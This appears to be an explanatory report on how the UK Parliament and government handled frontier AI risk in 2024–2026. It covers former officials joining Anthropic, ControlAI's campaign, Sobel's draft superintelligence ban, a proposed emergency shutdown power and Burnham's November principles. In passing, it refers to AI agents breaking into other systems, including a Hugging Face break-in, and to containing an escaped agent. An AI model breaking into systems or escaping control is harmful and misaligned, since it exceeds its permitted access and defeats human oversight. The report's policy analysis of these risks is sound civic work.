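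The Cabinet Office was concerned that Booth-Smith might use his contacts and knowledge of government contracts to help Anthropic win more business. Anthropic had signed an agreement with the government in February 2025 to explore uses of AI in public services. ACOBA also saw a risk in the job because external affairs work largely involves influencing people.

Booth-Smith replied that he had applied for an advertised post and that his knowledge of government policy was out of date. He said he had come across Anthropic only once while in Downing Street, at Sunak's meeting with the heads of three AI companies in May 2023, where he had observed without speaking. Anthropic assured ACOBA that other staff would do any lobbying of the UK government.

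Nothing on the public record suggests that he broke either set of rules. The committee had invited Anthropic, and the programme named his employer, so it was clear that he was not a neutral expert. His role as a legislator is a bigger worry, because any bill on frontier AI has to pass through the Lords, where he can speak and vote as long as he declares his job. The ban on seeking an exclusive benefit would hardly restrict him, since a bill that weakened the rules for every developer would not help Anthropic alone.

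### Matt Clifford and ARIA

After the Bletchley Park summit, Clifford wrote the AI action plan for Sir Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. From 2022 he also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. MPs had relied on his expertise too. He gave evidence as ARIA's chair to Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, according to its *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025).

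On 2 September 2026, Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its relations with governments outside North America and would stay on at ARIA. Two days later, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, which the House of Commons published. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, and she asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. On 6 September, Clifford decided to resign.

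BIST had already approved the arrangement. Science minister McDonald (2026) told Onwurah that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed them under the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies. In August they agreed that he could continue if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and kept ARIA's information away from the company. Parliament did not learn of this until the job became public.

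Matt Clifford quit as ARIA chair over his new job at Anthropic, saying he did not want it to distract from ARIA's work. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said he had no involvement in, or access to, ARIA's commercial discussions with the company. The Next Web found no allegation or evidence that he had behaved improperly.

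ARIA's chair stayed on until 6 November at the government's request, under tighter conditions. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to BIST every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. This gave ARIA time to look for a successor, but it also meant that its chair was on Anthropic's payroll for two months, which was the situation MPs had objected to.

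McDonald's reply was fairly full and arrived on the day Onwurah had asked for it. It covered only the ARIA half of her letter and left her questions on AI safety to Narayan. He said he was confident in the safeguards, but he had also told officials to look at ways of strengthening how BIST handles conflicts of interest. He described the August assessment without including it. He did not answer her most useful question, which was whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

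In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked ministers to publish the assessment and to say whether they would review the rules on moves from senior policy jobs to technology companies. He also complained that BIST had not told his committee about the resignation.

### Why do expertise and interest come together?

Sunak, who still sits in the Commons, is now a senior adviser to Anthropic, according to the register of MPs' interests (UK Parliament, 2025). The Prime Minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, his chief of staff and his representative there have all gone to work for the same developer. They did so openly, and a company that wants to understand governments would naturally hire people who have run one. But three of the people best placed to explain to MPs how Britain came to rely on voluntary testing are now paid by Anthropic.

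Technical experts have similar ties. All four witnesses on the first panel in October had worked for or alongside a developer. Lawrence's Cambridge post is named after DeepMind, as the witness list in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) shows. His post illustrates how hard it is to find an expert with no connection to a developer, though it doesn't mean he takes the company's side.

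Experts' ties to AI companies exist largely because frontier models are so expensive that only a few companies can afford to build them. Nearly everyone who has worked on such a model has therefore worked for one of those companies. A committee that excluded everyone with such ties would have lost Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at AISI, and the former employees who warned about their old employers.

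Critics of the industry can have interests too. Some run organisations that would gain influence or funding if Parliament took their warnings seriously, and former employees may still own shares in AI companies. Members who lack their own staff also depend on outsiders for administration and drafting, as well as evidence. The APPG on AI has an outside secretariat, and the campaign group ControlAI has drafted a bill.

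In 2024 a Lords committee's report on large language models warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL, a body for technology lawyers. Regulatory capture is when regulators end up serving the industry they are supposed to control. The committee also wanted safeguards against "groupthink", as IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reported, and it thought the safety debate had focused too much on catastrophe.

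Byrne's committee partly dealt with this by hearing from witnesses with conflicting interests. A former employee has reason to point out what the company leaves out, and the company has reason to correct any exaggeration. This works less well where the witnesses agree. Developers and their fiercest critics both tend to think AI will soon be enormously powerful, so a committee that hears only from them may never hear that belief challenged.

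### Which remedies would help?

Declarations of interest are the easiest remedy. Anyone can look up Sunak's job with Anthropic, and a committee could ask every expert witness to list their employers, shareholdings and funders before a hearing. But a declaration only helps if it is complete. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) says that members disclosed their personal shareholdings to the agency, but the agency did not publish them. Ministers said in March 2026 that they would look closely at the transparency of lobbying in general, according to Parallel Parliament's *Central Government* (2026).

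Recusal suits an occasional conflict of interest. A board member whose spouse works for one applicant can leave the room for that decision. It suited Clifford's case badly because so much of ARIA's work involves AI that a chair who recused himself each time could not do the job properly. The Lords could adopt a strict version that barred any member employed by an AI developer from voting on AI bills. That seems reasonable for so few people, although peers with jobs in banking or energy would ask why the rule didn't apply to them.

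**Cooling-off periods** are harder to judge. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argues that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position later. AI changes quickly, so much of that knowledge will be out of date by the end of a two-year ban. The official advice on Sunak's job, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, made this point after only 14 months, while admitting it was hard to show that everything he knew was obsolete. Contacts, however, stay useful for much longer. But a long ban might discourage experts from joining AISI, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee believes the government must protect AISI's access to talent.

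Of these remedies, only a larger permanent technical staff would make Parliament less dependent on people with a vested interest. A few researchers with recent laboratory experience could check a developer's claims before a hearing and write the follow-up questions. The US Congress once had such a body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which employed about ten times as many people as POST does now. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, so a permanent staff needs political support as well as money.

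The Commons administration is going through a savings programme. In March 2026 it had no plans to hire more people even for the office that handles MPs' parliamentary questions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Table Office* (2026). The Lords increased its total staff by 16% in the five years to March 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2025), but that figure covers every kind of job.

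Parliament would also struggle to match the developers' pay, and a researcher's inside knowledge would soon go out of date. Short secondments from universities or AISI would be cheaper and easier to renew, and POST's doctoral fellowships already work roughly this way. None of these people could see a company's confidential records unless the company agreed or the law required it. But a committee would have a stronger case for seeing a document like METR's full report if it could name a qualified reader who had no stake in any developer and was bound to secrecy.

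## Has cross-party pressure changed government policy?

Ministers have so far changed their stated principles on AI but not the law. In February 2024 a Lords committee told ministers that fears of AI wiping out humanity were exaggerated. In November 2026 the Prime Minister told MPs that people had to stay in control of AI and that the decisive choices would come soon. Campaigners, committees, a summer of incidents and a change of Prime Minister may each have influenced the government between those dates.

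### Where Parliament stood in 2024

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee had spent several months on an inquiry into large language models. Its members thought talk of extinction was drawing attention away from fraud, bias and the chance to build a British industry. But they considered a disaster that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain possible, though unlikely, within three years. That period ends in February 2027, and no such disaster has happened so far. The committee also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, because it thought relying on a few firms' promises was naive.

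The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report in May 2024, just before the general election. It agreed with the Conservative government that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors, but doubted that £10 million would be enough to prepare them. It also complained that developers had not given the AI Safety Institute the access it needed. It asked the next government to say in advance what conditions would trigger a new law, and to tell Parliament every quarter whether they had been met.

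The peers were less worried about catastrophe than the MPs but asked for a stricter rule. The MPs' idea of a trigger might have been more useful, but Labour does not appear to have published one. If it had, members could have asked in July 2026 whether the Hugging Face break-in met it.

### The AI bill that never arrived

Before winning the election, Labour promised binding regulation for the companies with the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but did not list an AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would follow within a year. It would turn developers' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and put AISI at arm's length from ministers.

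Ministers then put off a consultation on the bill in early 2025, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration. By the summer Kyle was talking about a bigger bill that would also deal with copyright, and in September he moved to another department. A witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government's public position on AI was "uncritical and deregulatory", and that it had great ambitions for adoption but was doing little about risk.

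Members repeatedly asked when the government would introduce its AI bill, but ministers would not give a date. In November 2025 one told the Lords, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Two months later an MP asked about progress, the timetable and any interim steps, and Narayan similarly replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions". Ministers had promised duties for developers two years earlier, but by July 2026 they were promoting a different bill, meant to help the industry grow. Westminster Brief records one telling peers that this "regulation for growth Bill" would help Britain seize the opportunities of AI.

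### Did debates in Parliament change anyone's mind?

Backbenchers debated AI in settings where they could not force a vote on policy. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Dawn Butler, a vice-chair of the APPG on AI, chaired it, and Narayan answered his first debate there as a minister. In the Parallel Parliament extracts, he thanks the speakers and then turns first to prosperity, which he expects science, technology and AI to lead.

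Peers were more willing to discuss superintelligence directly. Lord Fairfax called its arrival "the most pressing issue facing humanity" when he opened the debate of 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, a speaker in another Lords debate took up a comparison with the Warnock committee on fertility treatment. The speaker argued that Baroness Warnock had proposed a 14-day limit on research on human embryos well before scientists could keep one alive that long, and that other countries had followed (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

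The limit on embryo research that Parliament put into law in 1990 is a good precedent for acting early, because researchers did not come close to it until 2016. It is a weaker precedent for enforcement, because a British regulator can license the laboratories that do embryo research in Britain, while most frontier AI development happens abroad.

In the debate of 4 June 2026, support for legislation did not follow party lines. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, wanted a cross-sector AI bill at once. Lord Harper, a former Conservative cabinet minister, favoured common principles but did not support a single AI regulator, according to Parallel Parliament. He wanted existing regulators to apply the principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation.

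Harper's concern about balance is reasonable. A regulator responsible only for AI risk would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a new medicine, so it would have an incentive to be too cautious. Sceptics could also point out that no catastrophe had followed two years of warnings, and that a law written in 2024 with chatbots in mind might already have needed rewriting for agents. However, point-of-use regulation gives existing regulators no responsibility for the risks of building frontier models, so they cannot balance those risks against the benefits.

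The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to six members from each House, approached AI through everyday harms. Its report, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), records that it questioned Narayan in February, with Onwurah sitting in from the SIT Committee. Much of the report deals with discrimination, privacy and how people can get redress, but its conclusion was sweeping. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, called for new legislation and a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

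In 2024 the Lords committee treated everyday harms and catastrophe as competing for ministers' attention. By September 2026 members worried about either one were asking for a law, but they might not want the same law. A bill about biased welfare decisions would do little to contain an escaped AI agent, so a minister could satisfy some of these members while disappointing the rest.

### ControlAI's campaign

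ControlAI, the group that wants to make AISI a regulator, has run the most sustained campaign on superintelligence at Westminster. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, and his colleagues want governments to ban the development of superintelligence. The group began briefing UK politicians in November 2024 and has since briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office.

Staff contact a politician, usually without an introduction, and ask for a meeting. They explain why they think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and ask the politician to sign a public statement. They then look for supporters willing to hold a debate or table an amendment.

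The statement's signatories agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should deliver the binding regulation it has promised. It also cites scientists and company chiefs who have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It does not mention a ban, so a member can sign it without supporting one.

The campaign grew quickly, passing 100 supporters in December 2025 and reaching 125 by 5 May 2026, including 32 members of the devolved legislatures. In late July, Fortune (2026) put its support at more than 125 lawmakers, so either recruitment had slowed or the figure was out of date. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, was helping to lead the campaign by then. Supporters include Viscount Camrose, a Conservative former minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who co-chairs the APPG on AI.

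### How effective was the campaign?

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including ones on climate change, Palestine and an EU referendum. They looked at how many supporters each campaign recruited, how long this took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient. Only about three of its staff worked on briefing UK politicians. Just under half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

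The evaluation has obvious limits, some of which the authors acknowledge. The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with the campaign. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft, and the authors chose the comparison campaigns themselves.

ControlAI's share of support is smaller when only Westminster is counted. Its 125 supporters are reported as about 8.9% of parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the Commons and Lords. But 32 of those supporters sit in neither House, and excluding them brings the share below 7%. The remaining 93 are almost equally split between the two Houses, so ControlAI recruited fewer than 50 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for an EU referendum, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, though it started with a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic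 press and an issue voters already knew about.

Collecting signatures does not necessarily change government policy. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign for a climate law in May 2005, and the government announced a bill 18 months later. ControlAI had no comparable success after 16 months. The speed of recruitment alone cannot support the recommendation that more funding for ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options for reducing extinction risk.

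Between October 2024 and December 2025, ministers' published diaries showed at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and its supporters, against about one with ControlAI. This shows how much easier it was for companies to put their case directly to ministers, although the comparison is not like-for-like because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers.

### What would Sobel's bill do?

Sobel is also the MP behind ControlAI's main attempt to change the law, a draft bill. In July he argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would endanger the country that built it as much as anyone else. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

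ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft it prepared before Sobel introduced the bill, has 42 clauses.

| Clauses | What they would do |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Define superintelligence and its "precursors", which include computing power, skills such as hacking, and AI that does AI research |
| 7–11 | Ban anyone, including the government, from developing superintelligence deliberately or recklessly, or from deploying or operating it |
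| 12–16 | Make designated suppliers of computing power record their customers, make developers take precautions against improving dangerous skills, and ban automated AI research |
| 17–24 | Set penalties, make individuals liable, and protect whistleblowers and people who report their own mistakes |
| 25–31 | Let the government inspect companies, preserve evidence and stop dangerous work |
| 32–35 | Require ministers to seek a global ban, prepare for emergencies and report to Parliament every year |
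| 36–42 | Define remaining terms, limit the offences to activity in the UK and bring the Act into force after three months |

Clause 3 defines an AI system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. A prosecutor would struggle to prove this about an unfinished system, so most of the bill's practical effect would come from its rules on precursors.

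Those rules are very broad. Anyone who deliberately made a model materially better at breaking into computers independently would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and could go to prison for life. That could include security companies, which train models to find weaknesses so that they can fix them, because clause 7 rules out good intentions as a defence. The word "independently" gives them some protection, since it covers only systems that work without meaningful human direction, but a security company might want that kind of system.

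The ban on automated AI research would affect work already under way, since Anthropic says AI led about a quarter of its research and development in August. A company could presumably comply by having a person approve the plan before each important stage. That would slow the work, which is part of the bill's purpose.

Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. But work done wholly outside the UK would not be an offence, so Google DeepMind would face the greatest restrictions, while OpenAI and Anthropic could continue their research in California. One objection is that DeepMind might move its most advanced work abroad. Supporters see a domestic ban as the first step towards an international one, and the bill would require ministers to seek a treaty.

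Parts of the bill might appeal to MPs who oppose a ban. Inspectors could test a company's model without the company watching or recording the test. Ministers could order a company to stop a dangerous activity for up to six months, even if it had broken no law, and would have to explain any renewal to Parliament. These clauses would help fill the gaps that *Guardrails for growth* later identified in access to models and in powers to stop dangerous activity.

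The draft also needed more work. Clause 20 sets the punishment for an offence under clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9), and clause 13(7) covers how often ministers review their assessments. The draft gives the powers to the Home Secretary, although AISI is in the Cabinet Office. This would add another department and select committee to an already confusing system.

### How did Parliament and the government respond?

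Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher to make a short speech in favour of a new law. The government had already said that it did not think a ban was the "right approach", but that it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, Figueiredo (2026) reported that day in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham on 11 September, asking him to support the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, notes that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the Labour left, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, both signed. Fewer Westminster parliamentarians signed the letter than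 ControlAI's statement, but they made a stronger demand by publicly supporting a ban.

The government still refused. The bill's second reading, normally a bill's first full debate, was set for Friday 13 November, but that debate probably did not happen. Six days later, Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first on the subject in the main Commons chamber. Lake planned to call for binding rules and for limits on "runaway machine intelligence".

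Bills like Sobel's usually fail because they run out of time. At the start of a session, 20 MPs win a ballot that gives their bills priority on the few Fridays available. Ten minute rule bills wait behind them. If the Commons does not reach a bill by the end of the day, one MP can block it by shouting "object". According to Parallel Parliament, such a bill is unlikely to progress without a high place in the queue or unanimous consent. The government could make time, but has no reason to do so for a bill it opposes.

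Members introduce these bills anyway because they attract attention and give campaigners a text to argue for. Sobel's bill succeeded in attracting attention, including international coverage. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) discusses it alongside a similar effort in the United States. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* names Senator Bernie Sanders as the American sponsor and says his bill is also likely to struggle, because the Trump administration favours AI development.

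### Could ministers shut down an AI system in an emergency?

Six months earlier, on 18 March 2026, Sobel and other MPs had tried a narrower approach by tabling New Clause 12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order a data centre or AI system to shut down in an emergency, such as a large attack on critical infrastructure or a serious threat to human life. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it, including McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

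Trying to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was a shrewder way to seek a change in the law than a private member's bill, because the government wants the bill to pass and will find time for it. But a government with a majority can defeat an amendment it dislikes, and many amendments never reach a vote. A backbencher's best hope is often that ministers will offer a weaker version to avoid an argument.

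The House had not considered the amendment by early May. The government had shown no sign of conceding by the end of November, when the Prime Minister's Office described the bill without mentioning a shutdown power. The office promised a different amendment, which would commit ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

An emergency power could be useful if the dangerous system was running in Britain, but it would have done little about the Hugging Face break-in if OpenAI's agents were running on computers in the United States. Turning off a data centre could also cut off hospitals and businesses unconnected to the emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* sensibly presents the power as a last resort, but ministers would need to know in advance what else each data centre supports.

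### How did government policy change?

The timeline compares the main attempts to influence ministers with what the government said or did at about the same time.

| Date | Pressure and events | Government position |
|---|---|---|
| February–May 2024 | Lords committee calls extinction fears exaggerated; SIT Committee backs existing regulators, with reservations | Conservative ministers rely on existing regulators |
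| July–November 2024 | Labour takes office; ControlAI begins its briefings | King's Speech promises legislation on powerful models; Kyle says a bill will follow |
| 2025 | ControlAI gains more than 100 supporters; MPs debate AI safety | Ministers delay the consultation and cannot give a date for a bill |
| January–June 2026 | Lords debates; shutdown amendment | Ministers still give no timetable |
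| July–August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclose incidents | Ministers promote a regulation for growth bill; Burnham replaces Starmer |
| September 2026 | Sobel's bill; letter from more than 70 members; Joint Committee report | Government rejects a ban but explores targeted action |
| October 2026 | BIST Committee questions developers and officials | Officials say the government has not decided how or when to act |
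| 18–28 November 2026 | *Guardrails for growth*; Lake's debate | Burnham speaks to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| 29–30 November 2026 | AISI's letter; Liaison Committee hearing | Burnham sets out four principles and plans an international agreement |

### Why did Burnham act in November?

Burnham had prepared what he told the Liaison Committee on 30 November. He said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking and that comments from various sources had pointed to "a change in our posture". When Byrne asked about the leading laboratories, Burnham said he had intervened because of conversations with them, advice from AISI and discussions with other leaders, according to Byrne's transcript.

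Burnham's account is the most direct evidence available, and the dates fit it. He spoke to Dario Amodei and Sir Demis Hassabis on 28 November, and AISI wrote to him the next day. The letter also gave him a reason not to wait, warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once the acceleration was "already under way" (quoted in Self 2026, *Burnham*). But the letter can hardly have started the process, since it arrived the day before he announced four principles and an international plan. AISI had probably been giving ministers similar advice in private for some time.

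Developers' warnings probably carried more weight because the companies have a financial reason to reassure ministers. If Amodei and Hassabis told Burnham they were worried, he could no longer treat loss of control as mainly a campaigners' concern. They also had a commercial interest in rules that would bind their rivals too, so their advice was not neutral.

Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Attackers had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and he believed they had used AI tools. The attack was probably persuasive in Whitehall because ministers are more accountable for an attack on their own department than for one on an American company.

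The summer's incidents did not immediately produce a new policy. According to Breese, ministers had still not agreed on what to do by October. But the incidents changed the debate by giving members real cases to discuss. From July, ministers could no longer refuse to give a date for a bill without having to explain why agents were already breaking into other people's systems.

The change of Prime Minister may have helped too. Burnham was not tied to Starmer's decision to delay the AI bill, and he moved AISI closer to his office. But the change of leader does not explain the timing by itself, because Burnham had been in office for four months before he announced the principles, and his government rejected Sobel's ban in September.

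Committees can reasonably claim some influence, since Burnham's principles overlap with the BIST Committee's recommendations, but the overlap is weak evidence because many researchers and campaigners have proposed the same things. The Liaison Committee more clearly influenced how the announcement happened. Its hearing gave Burnham a deadline for having a position and let MPs question him as soon as he announced it.

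ControlAI's influence on policy is harder to see. By May 2026 it had 125 supporters, had helped bring about two Lords debates and had advised Sobel on his amendment, yet ministers' answers had barely changed. Burnham has not accepted its main demand, a ban. The September letter asked him to use the G20 to seek an agreement, and he says he promised that month to put AI at the top of the agenda. It is unclear whether the letter influenced that promise or officials were already planning it.

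The campaign probably had more effect on Parliament than on government policy. It gave dozens of members a reason to learn about loss of control before it became front-page news, and a bill to discuss when it did. That may have made it easier for Burnham to act, since politicians from several parties had already taken a stronger position than his.

Warnings from AISI and the developers were probably the immediate cause of the November announcement. The incidents and cyber-attacks made these warnings more believable, and committees and campaigners made them harder for ministers to ignore. Published records of ministers' meetings and the advice they received before 30 November would help test this explanation. MPs could ask for the dates of AISI's earlier warnings without asking to see the warnings.

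### New principles or new law?

The November announcements contain more than words, but they put few legal duties on developers.

| Announcement | What it changes | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Four principles | Sets the government's position for talks with other countries | No |
| "Manchester Compact" on AI | Gives Britain a goal for its G20 presidency | Not unless countries agree on it and put it into law |
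| AISI's international standards | Gives governments a proposal to discuss | No |
| AI Cabinet committee | Brings ministers together under Burnham's chairmanship | No |
| £500 million from the Budget | Pays for testing frontier AI and for better cyber defences | No |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Puts security duties on essential services, data centres and managed IT providers | Only where a developer runs a service the bill covers |

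The Cabinet committee could matter because no existing committee had a specific brief for science or technology. The new committee gives ministers a place to settle the disagreements that held up decisions in October. But Cabinet committees meet in private, so MPs will not see which minister opposed a law or why.

The money is also a real commitment. Better testing could give ministers earlier warning of a dangerous model, although AISI would still depend on developers for access. The £500 million covers schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI.

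Burnham can promise only to seek an international agreement. Countries with different interests would have to agree on what counts as human control, who checks it and what happens to a company that refuses to comply. Even then, Parliament would probably need to pass a law before the agreement could impose enforceable duties on companies in Britain.

Ministers already plan to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and could try to add a duty on developers to report serious incidents that affect Britain. Members would first need to establish that the duty fits within the bill's scope. If it does, ministers could put part of Burnham's transparency principle into law without waiting for a global agreement or a separate AI bill.
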